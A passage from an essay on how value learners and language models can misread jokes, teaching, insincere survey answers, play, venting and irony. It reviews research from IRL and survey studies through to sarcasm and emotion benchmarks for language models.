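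A standard IRL method learned the true values of the tiles more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing, although the method had no model of teaching. The detours helped because people designed them for an observer who takes behavior at face value. If someone keeps stepping on orange tiles, orange is probably safe. But the researchers also made the task easier by preventing the method from assigning a positive value to any colored tile. Without that restriction, the method might have inferred that someone who kept circling over orange tiles liked them.

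In other work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that a demonstration depends on both people understanding that the demonstrator is trying to convey something as well as do the task. This shared understanding gives a pause or an exaggerated movement its meaning. Without it, an observer may think that a teacher who washes her hands slowly and carefully is worried about germs.

### The cost of wrongly assuming that someone is teaching

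*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) explains why it is risky for a robot to assume that people are teaching it, even though the assumption might help if people often do. In the paper, people are literal if they simply do the task, and pedagogic if they try to teach the robot what they want.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and needs to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It sees a woman take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds. If it assumes that she is literal, it becomes 67 percent sure that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes that she is teaching, it becomes certain. So if she was just on her way somewhere and could have taken either route, assuming that she was teaching makes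 the robot wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. A literal robot is one that assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. Then:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

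The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot, by definition, responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, also by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person. The second and fourth terms are the two kinds of mistake, so this proves that taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

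They then tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on the colored tiles. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could have been due to chance. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't. The literal model described the behavior of 30 percent of the teaching group better than the pedagogic model did. When the researchers simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explained only part of the result, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

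Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of this mixture didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict people's behavior better than another and still be worse at inferring what they want, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the boring task.

The proof supports taking everything literally only because it assumes that the person and the learner want the same outcome. Its second inequality holds only because the teacher changes her behavior to help a literal learner. The teenager changes his to mislead anyone who takes him literally, so a literal learner may do worse with him than with someone who isn't performing. The third inequality is still a useful warning that sincere people are the ones harmed when a learner suspects a performance.

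### Survey answers that express loyalty

Survey researchers face this trade-off regularly. People may answer a political question to support their side rather than to report what they believe, which political scientists call expressive responding. Expressive responding is usually hard to prove because someone who gives a false answer may believe it.

In January 2017, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Within days, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017) describes how they showed people photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked half of them which photo had more people. Obama's clearly did, so hardly anyone could honestly get the question wrong. But 15 percent of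 Trump voters chose Trump's photo, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

The other half had to say which photo came from which inauguration. Of the Trump voters, 41 percent were wrong, compared with 8 percent of Clinton voters and 21 percent of nonvoters. That difference is harder to interpret, because someone who hadn't seen the photos might honestly guess that the bigger crowd was for the candidate they liked. People who were asked only which crowd was bigger didn't need to guess. A learner that took their answers literally would conclude that one in seven Trump voters can't tell which of two crowds is bigger.

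Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller. So some people do answer this way, and the dispute is about how often they do so on ordinary questions. The crowd question was unusual because the wrong answer was so obviously wrong and the subject had just been in the news. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reviewed the wider research and found only limited evidence of insincere answers on divisive political topics.

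One way to test for insincerity is to pay people for correct answers, so that cheering for their side can cost them money. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes such an experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham. After the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative, which raised the suspicion that their answers were insincere. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to predict economic figures that the government hadn't published yet, so nobody could look up the answers. He offered some of them, chosen at random, $2 for a correct prediction.

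Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the payment and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The payment was only two dollars, but people who could earn it tried harder. They spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look up information. Graham accepts that the test could have missed a small amount of expressive responding.

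Payment does shrink the gap between the parties on some other questions. Graham points out that this still doesn't prove people were lying, because their loyalties may have biased how they worked out an answer. The difference matters for a value learner because a man who says the economy is booming just to annoy the pollster won't act on it, while one who has talked himself into it may buy a new car. A learner that dismissed every partisan answer as cheering would miss many sincere beliefs.

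### Joking answers in youth surveys

Teenagers sometimes give false survey answers because they find it funny. In one survey, 253 students claimed to have an artificial limb, and 99 percent of them were joking, according to MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014).

A few jokers can badly distort what a survey finds about a small group. In a hypothetical survey of 10,000 students, 100 really belong to a minority, and 5 percent of honest students in both the minority and the majority have used cocaine. Another 100 students claim, as a joke, to belong to the minority and to have used cocaine. The survey then shows 200 minority members, 105 of whom have used cocaine, so the minority's rate appears to be 52.5 percent instead of 5 percent, although only 1 percent of the students were joking. If the same 100 jokers had claimed to belong to the majority, its rate would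 have appeared to rise only to about 6 percent.

Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, an educational psychologist who coined the term "mischievous responders", looked for this effect in a 2012 survey of more than 11,800 students at 22 Wisconsin high schools. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* explains that he chose ten questions with rare answers that a joker might enjoy giving, such as being blind or exceptionally tall, and counted how many each student gave. About 2 percent of students gave three or more. The share was 11.7 percent among students who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ) and 1.5 percent among those who said they were heterosexual.

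In the full data, more than 25 percent of students who said they were transgender reported frequent thoughts of suicide, against 1.2 percent of their peers. The figure for transgender students fell to less than 1 percent when the researchers left out suspected jokers, the students with three or more rare answers. AERA's *Study*, a press release from the American Educational Research Association, reports that suspected jokers also raised the gap in recent cocaine use between LGBQ and heterosexual students from 4 percentage points to 12.

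These figures depend on the suspected jokers really being jokers. In *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, Phillips, Felt and colleagues object to a later version of the screening method that counted answers about pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school. All three are more common among young people in sexual minorities, so the screen may remove students who told the truth. They add that a smaller gap after screening isn't evidence that the screen works, and that students may also give strange answers because they are tired or don't understand the question. Researchers would have to ask students to find out whether they were joking.

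Phillips and colleagues criticize different questions from Robinson-Cimpian's ten, but they cite many studies, using different methods, that found real differences in health between these groups. When a screen almost eliminates such a difference, it may have removed some students who really were in danger along with the jokers. Filtering jokes out of feedback on chatbots risks a similar mistake.

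The two errors also have different consequences. A researcher who takes a joke seriously gets a wrong statistic, but one who dismisses a sincere answer about suicide as a joke leaves a student who needs help out of the data.

### Training the recommender

Survey respondents may be performing for a pollster, a party or their friends, while people who use a streaming service sometimes act for the learner itself, the recommendation algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studied this with a custom music player, varying what listeners knew about the algorithm and how much their choices would affect what came next. The results suggest that strategic behavior is common. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said they also behave strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignore things they like so that the platform won't recommend too much of the same.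 These are self-reports, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The Boltzmann formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose a woman enjoys a particular Christmas song, but expects that playing it will fill her recommendations with carols until January. On an invented scale, skipping the song is worth 0, hearing it is worth 1, and the carols that follow are worth −3. Playing it is therefore worth −2 to her overall:

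value of playing = enjoyment now + expected effect on later recommendations = 1 − 3 = −2

With β at 1, she will play it about 12 percent of the time. A learner that ignores the effect on later recommendations will infer from this that the song itself has a value of −2, and so will treat a song she enjoys as one she dislikes.

To correct this, the learner would need information about how she thinks the algorithm works, and she may be wrong. If she expected dozens more carols, she would skip the song even if the platform would have suggested only two. If the platform began to treat some skips as strategic, listeners who noticed might change their behavior again.

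The mistake does little harm, though, when a recommender is choosing her next song. She wants fewer carols, and a recommender that takes her skips literally gives her fewer. In Milli and Dragan's terms, she is a pedagogic person with a literal robot, and this works well as long as both want her to have the playlist she likes. The mistake matters more when another system uses the same record for a different purpose. An assistant that plans the music for her Christmas party from her listening history will leave out the one carol she wanted to hear.

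## Do jokes, games and venting still say something about a person's values?

A value learner that discards everything a person says or does in jest, in play or for show loses evidence about that person's values. Discarding it all is the simplest way to avoid these mistakes, such as concluding that a mother who deliberately loses a chess game to her son likes losing. But the learner would also miss how much she cares about his confidence, which few of her serious acts show as clearly.

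People choose which games to play, and with whom, for reasons they take seriously, so those choices are evidence of their values even when their moves in the game are not. Sometimes the moves are evidence too, as when someone playing a villain can't bring himself to rob a beggar, but the research on moves is much more mixed.

### Why accept unnecessary obstacles?

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A marathon runner is trying to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi. Suits observed that games require players to turn down the easier way, which would normally seem irrational.

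In passages that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces, Suits distinguishes three goals. The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that anyone could describe without knowing the game, such as a ball going through a hoop. The lusory goal is winning, which makes sense only in terms of the game. The player also has the goal of taking part, which Suits held is not strictly part of the game.

The values that basketball players would stand by on reflection are often their reasons for playing, such as exercise, company or the satisfaction of a good pass. A learner that took their behavior at face value would conclude that they want to put balls through hoops. But if they wanted that for its own sake, they could come back after hours with a ladder, as C. Thi Nguyen (2019) points out in *Games and the Art of Agency*. A better learner would conclude that they want to win, but could still miss why they play.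 The score doesn't reveal those reasons, so the learner would have to look at whom the players invite, when they stop and what they turn down.

### Wanting to win for an hour

Nguyen calls it achievement play when people play because they want to win or want something that winning brings, such as money. In striving play, they adopt a desire to win for the sake of the struggle and drop it afterward. Friends at a board game night may work hard to collect green tokens, then put them in a bag and forget about them.

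Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. He imagines that a professional offers free lessons to him but not to her. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept, but Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and less fun.

During a match, though, he tries his hardest. He argues that striving players have to, because anyone who kept the real purpose in mind would delay winning to prolong the struggle. A friend's ten-year-old son did this at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to lose, the boy gave him cash in order to bankrupt him again.

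Nguyen's shots may look just like those of a man who cares only about winning, so a learner could watch a thousand matches without finding out which kind of player he is. Seeing him turn down lessons once would be better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of people who play to win would accept the lessons, but only 30 percent of people who play for the struggle would. A refusal would then multiply the odds that he plays for the struggle rather than to win by seven.

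In some games, the fun comes from failing. Twister players try to keep their balance, but the funniest part is when everybody collapses. A learner could infer from the players' effort that they want to stay up, or from their laughter that they want to fall over, but an assistant that acted on either conclusion would spoil the game.

Nguyen doesn't think all play is like this. If he plays poker for money, he wants the money both in the game and outside it. He also thinks Suits's definition leaves out make-believe and some role-playing games, which may involve no obstacles. A learner can't assume that every goal in a game ends when the game does.

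In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, a reply to Nguyen, Elisabeth Camp finds temporary goals less unusual than he does. People regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for the sake of their health or social lives. She also argues that Nguyen relies on a traditional picture of people as having enduring goals, and that without it games look more like life, and both look riskier. If she is right, people may not fully control how much a temporary goal comes to matter to them. For example, someone who joins a knitting circle to meet people may come to care a great deal about knitting.

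### Goals that people make up

People also invent goals outside any established game. Gareth Wild set out to park in every spot in one grocery store's parking lot. An assistant that always found him the spot nearest the entrance would be helping with the wrong goal.

People often invent goals for themselves when they have nothing else to do. In *Explore, Exploit, Create* (2021), Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues let 140 adults and 19 children play freely. Both groups invented a wide variety of goals and went to some trouble to reach them, although nobody rewarded them for it.

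*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even foolish goals are useful because they give structure to a person's thinking. A goal helps someone decide which plans are worth considering, and while working on those plans they may come up with ideas that their existing knowledge would not have suggested. Other people can then use these ideas for their own purposes. Nguyen emphasizes the experience of struggling, while Chu and colleagues emphasize the ideas that come out of it. On both accounts, people can benefit from pursuing a goal even if reaching it is worth nothing to them.

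Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, reports that adults and children valued their goals from the moment they chose them, and stuck with them even when easier alternatives were available. This complicates value learning because IRL normally treats such persistence as a sign that the person wanted the outcome all along. If choosing a goal is enough to make people value it, they may persist just as stubbornly after an almost arbitrary choice.

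### Do players keep their morals in video games?

Video games can record every choice a player makes, so they would be a rich source of evidence if those choices reflected the player's morals. According to one theory, players switch off their moral concerns so they can keep enjoying the game. Shafer objects that this theory leaves out games that let players choose between good and evil acts.

In *Mirrored morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) gave 75 people a questionnaire about their moral concerns and then had them play the first act of the video game *Fallout 3*. Most players treated the characters as they might treat real people, and their questionnaire answers predicted differences in their choices. Players who behaved badly felt guiltier but enjoyed the game no less. Their guilt suggests that someone can rob a character in a game and still think robbery is wrong.

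*Elderly people and morality in virtual worlds* (Dogruel, Joeckel and Bowman, 2012) tested 116 older people in Germany and the United States. The players visited characters in a medieval-style world to collect photo albums. Five of the characters each faced a moral decision, and the player told them whether to violate a particular value, such as fairness or respect for authority. When the value was the one the player cared about most, according to a questionnaire, 16 percent chose the violation, compared with 56 percent when it was the one they cared about least.

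Given these figures, a single choice seems quite informative. Suppose a learner thinks a value is equally likely to be a player's most or least important one. If the player then violates it, the learner will be 78 percent sure that it is the least important.

But the gap may have little to do with differences between individuals. On average, the players cared most about avoiding harm and about fairness, and few of them violated either (17 and 7 percent). About half violated each of the other three values. If every player ranked harm or fairness highest and one of the other three lowest, and their choices depended only on the story in front of them, about 12 percent would violate their most important value and about 51 percent their least important. That gap is almost the same as the one the study found. The study may show that most people share some values and apply them in games, which is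 less useful for learning how one person differs from the rest. The German players also cared more than the Americans about harm and fairness, yet they violated both more often.

The main contrary result comes from *(A)morally Demanding Game?* (Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney, 2019), which analyzed the choices of 101 students in a game built for the study, with six moral decisions. The students' scores on a moral questionnaire explained only about 5 percent of the variation in their choices, an amount that could have been due to chance. Their gaming habits explained about 30 percent. The 18 students who said they usually play evil characters made about one more antisocial choice than otherwise similar players.

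This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. On average, the students made the kinder choice in more than five of the six decisions, so their choices varied too little to show clearly whether morals made a difference. Caring about harm did predict kinder choices when Hodge and colleagues considered it alongside the other moral scores. The students also described their usual style of play only after finishing the game, so what they had just done may have influenced their answers.

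Other experiments suggest that choices in a game depend on both the player and the game. *The effect of moral intuitions on decisions in video game play*, which replicated and extended earlier experiments, concludes that players' moral intuitions influence their decisions but that features of the game can change this influence. In *To Kill or Not to Kill*, Holl, Steffgen and Melzer (2022) had 101 people play *Detroit: Become Human* after describing the character as moral, as immoral or not at all. Players mostly acted morally in all three conditions, and even more so under time pressure, perhaps because acting morally is the default and acting immorally in a game takes some thought.

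If most players make good choices in a game, a good choice is weak evidence of any one player's values. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (2023) cites developers' figures that 10 percent of players chose evil in *Fable* and about a third chose the harsher path in *Mass Effect 3*. Evil choices are rarer, but players may make them for many reasons, including curiosity about what happens next. *Gaming Our Morality*, from Neuroscience News, describes research on a game called *The Great Fire*, in which about 10 percent of players tended to make whatever decision might help them win.

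A person's choices in a game may also reveal less about their values the more they play. Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012) describes early research suggesting that people first play by their real morals, then come to see the game as a game and play to win. A learner should probably give more weight to a player's first encounter with a begging character than to the fifth, because by then the player may know that the beggar is carrying a good sword.

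### Laughing at offensive jokes

In three Canadian studies that Gordon Hodson and colleagues published in 2010, people who favored some groups dominating others liked jokes about Mexicans, but not neutral jokes, more than other people did. They were also more inclined to see jokes in general as harmless fun, and people who saw jokes this way tended to be more prejudiced. Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson argued in 2004 that jokes that disparage a group make already prejudiced people more tolerant of discrimination. So "it's only a joke" is not strong evidence that the joke is unrelated to the speaker's views.

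But these are average differences between groups, so they are much weaker evidence about one man who laughs. He may have laughed because he liked the pun or to be polite to his boss. Liberal and conservative students found Stephen Colbert about equally funny but disagreed about whom he was mocking. The man may also wish he hadn't laughed. If he winces afterward and never repeats the joke, that is better evidence of the values he endorses than the laugh was.

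### What venting does for the person who vents

Venting is easier to mistake for a statement of values, because the person is usually upset about something real. In *Venting makes people prefer—and preferentially support—us over those we vent about*, Krems, Merrie and colleagues (2024) propose that venting to friends helps people compete for their friends' affection. They reject the idea that it relieves anger.

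In the first experiment, 204 women imagined a good friend talking to them about a mutual friend. In one version, the good friend sighed and said she was frustrated and hurt that the mutual friend had canceled dinner at the last minute. In another, she made the same complaint but began by calling the mutual friend a selfish bitch. In a third, she only mentioned having had dinner with the mutual friend and what that friend was watching on Netflix.

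The women rated how much they liked each friend and how close they felt to her, on a scale from −5 to 5. After the venting, the speaker scored 1.74 and the absent friend −0.41, a large difference. Neither of the other versions produced a reliable difference. In a later experiment, participants also favored the venter when dividing a benefit.

Calling someone a selfish bitch may make the speaker look bad for reasons that have nothing to do with venting, so another experiment removed the insults and the accusation of selfishness. Its two versions used almost the same words, but the speaker was hurt in one and angry in the other. Across the four experiments that compared venting with running the friend down, participants tended to judge speakers more favorably when they vented, and the people they talked about less favorably. Krems and colleagues think venting works because it hides any intention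 to harm the other person, perhaps even from the venter.

All this evidence comes from short stories, and The Psychologist notes that studies in more natural settings would help. The experiments also measured what listeners felt, so they can't show what venters want, such as whether a woman whose friends take her side was seeking their support or only wanted to complain about dinner.

Even so, a learner shouldn't ignore her. She minds sitting alone in a restaurant, and she would probably still say so next week. She may not stand by her claim that her friend never thinks about anybody else, and an assistant that stopped inviting the friend to things would be overreacting. The learner should be just as careful in drawing conclusions about the friend, who hasn't given her side of the story.

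### Wearing the vegan hat

In *The science behind ironic consumption* (Oxford University Press, 2019), the marketing researcher Caleb Warren recalls his 21st birthday. His friends took him to a dive bar in Atlanta, where they drank cheap beer, listened to Bon Jovi and played bingo for prizes such as Cookie Monster water wings. They thought the food, drink and music were disgusting. A learner inferring their tastes from the bill would have concluded that they liked what they ordered.

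*Ironic Consumption* (Warren and Mohr, 2019) reports five studies of when observers suspect this kind of irony. People were more likely to think someone was using a product ironically when it clashed with what they knew about that person. If Madison wears a hat that says "Vegan", a friend who knows she eats meat may think she is joking, but a stranger will probably take her for a vegan. These results show what observers think, not how often they are right.

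As with the skier who called a blizzard amazing, the learner needs some information about Madison's tastes before it can interpret her hat. Purchase records alone won't help much, because a sincere vegan could buy the same hat at the same price.

Claims of irony aren't reliable either. Warren calls ironic consumption "a security measure" in the University of Arizona's *Irony Is the New Black*, because people can escape the stigma of watching *Jersey Shore* by seeming to watch it ironically. Someone who loves the show has the same reason to claim irony. What people watch alone should be more informative, since they have no one to impress. A man who has watched six seasons by himself probably likes the show, even if he tells his friends he watches it ironically.

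### "Just joking"

Sometimes a speaker deliberately leaves it unclear how a remark should be taken. Krems and colleagues recount an example from Steven Pinker and colleagues about a driver stopped for speeding. He could pay the ticket or try to bribe the officer, but an honest officer might arrest him for offering a bribe. So he asks whether there is some way to take care of the ticket right now. A corrupt officer will understand, and an honest one will find it hard to prove that the driver meant a bribe.

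With invented numbers, let a ticket cost the driver 1 and an arrest 10, ignore the price of the bribe, and let p be the probability that the officer is corrupt:

expected cost of paying the ticket = 1

expected cost of an open bribe = 10 × (1 − p)

expected cost of a hint = 1 × (1 − p)

An open bribe is worth the risk only if the driver is more than 90 percent sure that the officer is corrupt. A hint is never worse than either alternative, provided that a corrupt officer understands it and an honest one lets it go.

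Someone can make a joke before knowing whether they mean it, and the reaction may settle the question. A man tells his flatmate, laughing, that the two of them should just get married. If she laughs too, he was joking. If she goes quiet and says "maybe", he may find that he meant it. Warren describes a similar strategy for someone who wears a dress made of balloons. If the dress catches on, she can say she wore it before it was cool, and if it doesn't, she can say she wore it ironically.

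In such cases, the learner can't recover the speaker's intention by detecting jokes more accurately, because the intention may depend on how the audience reacts. Asking the speaker afterward may not help either, since a speaker whose remark went badly has a reason to call it a joke. A learner that discarded every remark labeled a joke would then lose the ones other people disliked and keep the ones they welcomed, so it would overestimate how agreeable the speaker is.

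People who witness the same act can also frame it differently. Warren imagines a meat eater with vegetarian neighbors and a few meat-eating friends. If he wears the "Vegan" hat, the neighbors will take him for one of them and his friends will enjoy the joke. He may intend both. Wearing the hat shows that he wants to get along with the neighbors without giving up meat or his friends' good opinion, and an observer who asks whether he is joking would miss this.

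### How much can one act support?

Even a real link between non-literal conduct and values may say little about one person. If the correlation between how much people like a certain kind of joke and how prejudiced they are is r, then:

typical error knowing the reaction = typical error without it × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in this kind of research, reduces prediction error by only about 5 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 13 percent. Reductions of this size could be useful to a researcher who studies thousands of people, but they give an assistant little reason to treat one user as a bigot.

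The table sets out what a learner could reasonably infer from each kind of conduct, and what it would need other evidence to conclude.

| Conduct | Reasonable inference | Needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a game | The person values something about taking part | They want the game's goal once it is over |
| Moral choices in a video game | They probably share some common scruples | Their morals differ from other people's |
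| Enjoying an offensive joke | Prejudice is slightly more likely | They endorse what the joke expresses |
| Venting | Something upset them | They will act on it, or the absent person deserves it |
| Using a product ironically | They care what certain people think of them | They like or dislike the product |

Venting and jokes may each be weak evidence of what a person wants, but together they can noticeably change a learner's estimate. Suppose a learner starts out 10 percent sure that the nurse who told her sister she was quitting really wants to leave her job. She vents about the job every month, which is twice as likely if she wants to leave. She jokes about opening a café, which is one and a half times as likely. She has begun reading job advertisements, which is four times as likely. A learner that discards the venting and the jokes will be 31 percent sure that she wants to leave, while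 one that uses all three signs will be 57 percent sure. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three signs are independent. If they all came from the same bad week, the learner should be less confident.

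## How well do language models recognize irony, jokes and role-play?

The learner that weighed the nurse's venting needed an estimate of how much more often people joke about opening a café when they want to leave their jobs than when they don't. Armstrong proposed getting this kind of information from language models. That will only work if the models can correctly interpret people who don't mean what they say.

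Test scores often fail to separate three abilities. Suppose a nurse tells her sister, "I just love double shifts." The first ability is labeling the remark as sarcastic. The second is interpreting what she meant, which is probably that the shift was awful. The third is inferring what she values, such as fewer hours, more pay, a different job or her sister's sympathy. A model that labels the remark correctly may still be unable to infer which of these she wants. Researchers have often tested whether models can label sarcasm. They have tested interpretation less, and mostly with small or older models. There is hardly any evidence on whether models can infer values, and the closest tests look at what assistants store about their users.

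### Labeling sarcasm

In labeling tests, a model reads a text and decides whether it is sarcastic. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on four standard collections: two of political debate posts, one of tweets and one of dialogue from television shows. The labels come from annotators rather than the writers. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the model identifies sarcastic and sincere texts. Random guessing scores about 50 when half the texts are sarcastic.

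GPT-4o averaged 67.8, but its score fell to 55.7 when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 70.4 after training on examples from each collection. So part of the task is probably learning how a particular group of annotators uses the word "sarcastic".

Zhou and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of GPT-4o. One examines the literal meaning, for example, another what people would normally expect in the situation, and another rhetorical signs such as exaggeration. A final copy weighs their reports. This system scored 77.7 with labeled examples and 75.1 without them, so most of the improvement came from dividing the work. It helped most with tweets, raising the score from 63.2 to 87.1. With television dialogue, the score rose only from 65.8 to 69.3, and the labeled examples made no difference.

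These results are for a 2024 model, and the comparison includes no human score. Earlier programs did much worse when researchers tested them against writers' own labels.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, divide the task in a similar way but write down what they are looking for:

sarcastic if sign(literal evaluation) ≠ sign(expected evaluation)

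Both evaluations run from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and anything within 0.05 of zero counts as neutral. "Lovely weather", said in a blizzard, might get 0.9 for its literal meaning and −0.8 for what people normally think of blizzards, so the signs differ. The system also estimates whether the speaker intends sarcasm, and a simple statistical model combines these signals. Inoshita and Mizuno report that the system beats earlier methods on standard tests.

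But their system infers the situation from the text alone, and its expectations come from general social norms. If someone writes only "lovely weather", the system has no way to detect that it is snowing. Even with that information, it will misread the skier who likes blizzards, just as Kao and Goodman's listener would.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) tested 12 models that can read both text and images on 2,409 examples. The models disagreed, and the same model could change its answer when the researchers changed the prompt. The models tended to interpret the examples literally unless the prompt pushed them away from that reading. When the researchers added "neutral" as an option, the models often chose it. A learner that asks a model for the probability of irony may therefore get a different estimate if it words the question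 differently.

### Funny sentences and slang

A model can answer as people do without treating the same sentences as similar. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 211 students with several models on 240 sentences, which were sarcastic, funny, idiomatic, slang, emotional or ordinary. The students and the models rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether it was sarcastic, sentimental or concerning.

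The average ratings for each kind of sentence were often similar. GPT-4 came closest to the students' ratings, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. Llama-3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, did worst, and its correlations for funny, sarcastic and slang sentences often fell below 0.4.

The researchers also measured how far apart each pair of sentences was across all 40 questions, then checked whether the students and the models found the same pairs similar. The models matched the students less well than two halves of the student group matched each other. Within Google's Gemma series, models with 27 and 31 billion parameters came no closer to the students than one with 9 billion. This is some evidence that size alone won't fix the problem, but all three models are small compared with the leading ones.

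A weakness of the materials is that they count "I love your shirt, for now" as sarcastic and "I love your shirt" as the version without sarcasm, though a friend who hates the shirt could easily say the second one. The students and the models saw both sentences without a speaker or a situation, so their ratings show what the words suggest and not what anyone meant.

Humor is harder to score because people find different things funny. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humor, sarcasm, metaphor and similar subjects, points out that interpretation varies with a person's knowledge, culture and mood. This matters less for a value learner, which needs to detect that the speaker is joking but not to judge whether the joke is good.

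### Saying what the speaker meant

In one test of interpretation, a teacher calls a failing pupil "really sharp." The model must choose whether the teacher means that the pupil is smart, that the pupil is not very clever, that the pencils need sharpening, or that the exam was unfair. Mistral-7B, a small open model, assigned a 99 percent probability to "smart" and 0.2 percent to the right answer, "not very clever."

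Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues expanded this test into PragMega+ in 2025. They evaluated Mistral-7B on 25 ironic scenes and 25 in which the speaker means the remark literally. The people who wrote the scenes also decided the right answers, so the answers are a kind of author label, though the speakers are invented. The researchers did not compare the model with people.

On its own, Mistral-7B gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.48 in the ironic scenes and 0.95 in the literal ones. The researchers then had it interpret each remark under a literal and an ironic strategy and use the more likely one. The probability of the right meaning rose above 0.8 in the ironic scenes but fell to 0.77 in the literal ones. The model gave irony an average probability of 0.88 when the speaker was being ironic, but also 0.45 when the speaker was sincere.

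Whether this is an improvement depends on how common irony is. The overall average for the best version was 0.85, which implies about 0.93 for the ironic scenes. The change therefore adds about 0.45 to the model's score on each ironic remark and costs it 0.18 on each sincere one. If p is the share of remarks that are ironic, the change helps only when:

0.45 × p > 0.18 × (1 − p)

The changed model does better than the original when the share of ironic remarks, p, is greater than about 0.29. Half of the remarks in the test are ironic, so the change helps there. If one remark in fifty were ironic, the original model would do better (0.94 against 0.77).

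The RSA step added little. The best version with it scored 0.84, about the same as without it. When the researchers removed the model's initial estimates of which meanings were likely, that score fell to 0.51. The model relied mostly on what people usually think of pupils who fail exams, much as people relied on the picture in Kao and Goodman's weather study.

A small model's mistakes are poor evidence about much larger models. The more lasting lesson is that a benchmark needs sincere scenes as well as ironic ones, because with ironic scenes alone it would have missed the worse results on the sincere ones.

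### Inferring what the speaker feels

A speaker's feelings are closer to her values than her literal words are. For *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short scenes in which somebody speaks indirectly, for example by being sarcastic, passive-aggressive or strategically polite. The model reads each scene and chooses which of eight basic emotions the speaker feels. Three students also labeled each scene, and the majority's choice counted as correct. When all three disagreed, which happened in 31 percent of the scenes, another annotator decided.

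The best of seven models, Llama-3.1-70B, was right 25 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each scored about 19 percent, and random guessing would have scored 12.5 percent. Individual students matched the final answer 61 percent of the time on average. The gap was larger for sarcasm, where the models scored 15 percent and the students 64 percent.

The models did badly, but part of the gap between them and the students comes from the scoring. Each student's own vote helped decide the right answer, which raises the students' score. "Surprise" was the right answer in 23 percent of the scenes, so a program that always answered "surprise" would have beaten six of the seven models. The researchers also counted unreadable answers as wrong. GPT-5-mini gave unreadable answers 28 percent of the time, and when a step-by-step prompt eliminated them, its accuracy rose from 19 to 24 percent.

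In one scene, a programmer accidentally deletes most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three students thought the teammate felt sad. A model that chose anger would have recognized the sarcasm but received no credit.

Still, unclear labels can't easily explain all of the models' errors, because the models did worst on sarcasm, where the students agreed with each other most. Repeating the test with the stronger successors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini would be more useful than arguing further about these scores. A fairer test would also accept several emotions and ask the speaker which one was right, though that would require real speakers.

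### Weighing honesty against kindness

People also say things they don't quite mean in order to be kind. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how models handle this. They used an RSA model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people in 2020. The speaker has tasted a friend's cake and chooses what to say by adding up three kinds of value:

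total value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the friend will infer the speaker's real opinion. Kindness is how high a rating the friend will infer. Appearance is how well the remark makes the speaker seem to have the intended balance of honesty and kindness. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much the speaker cares about each.

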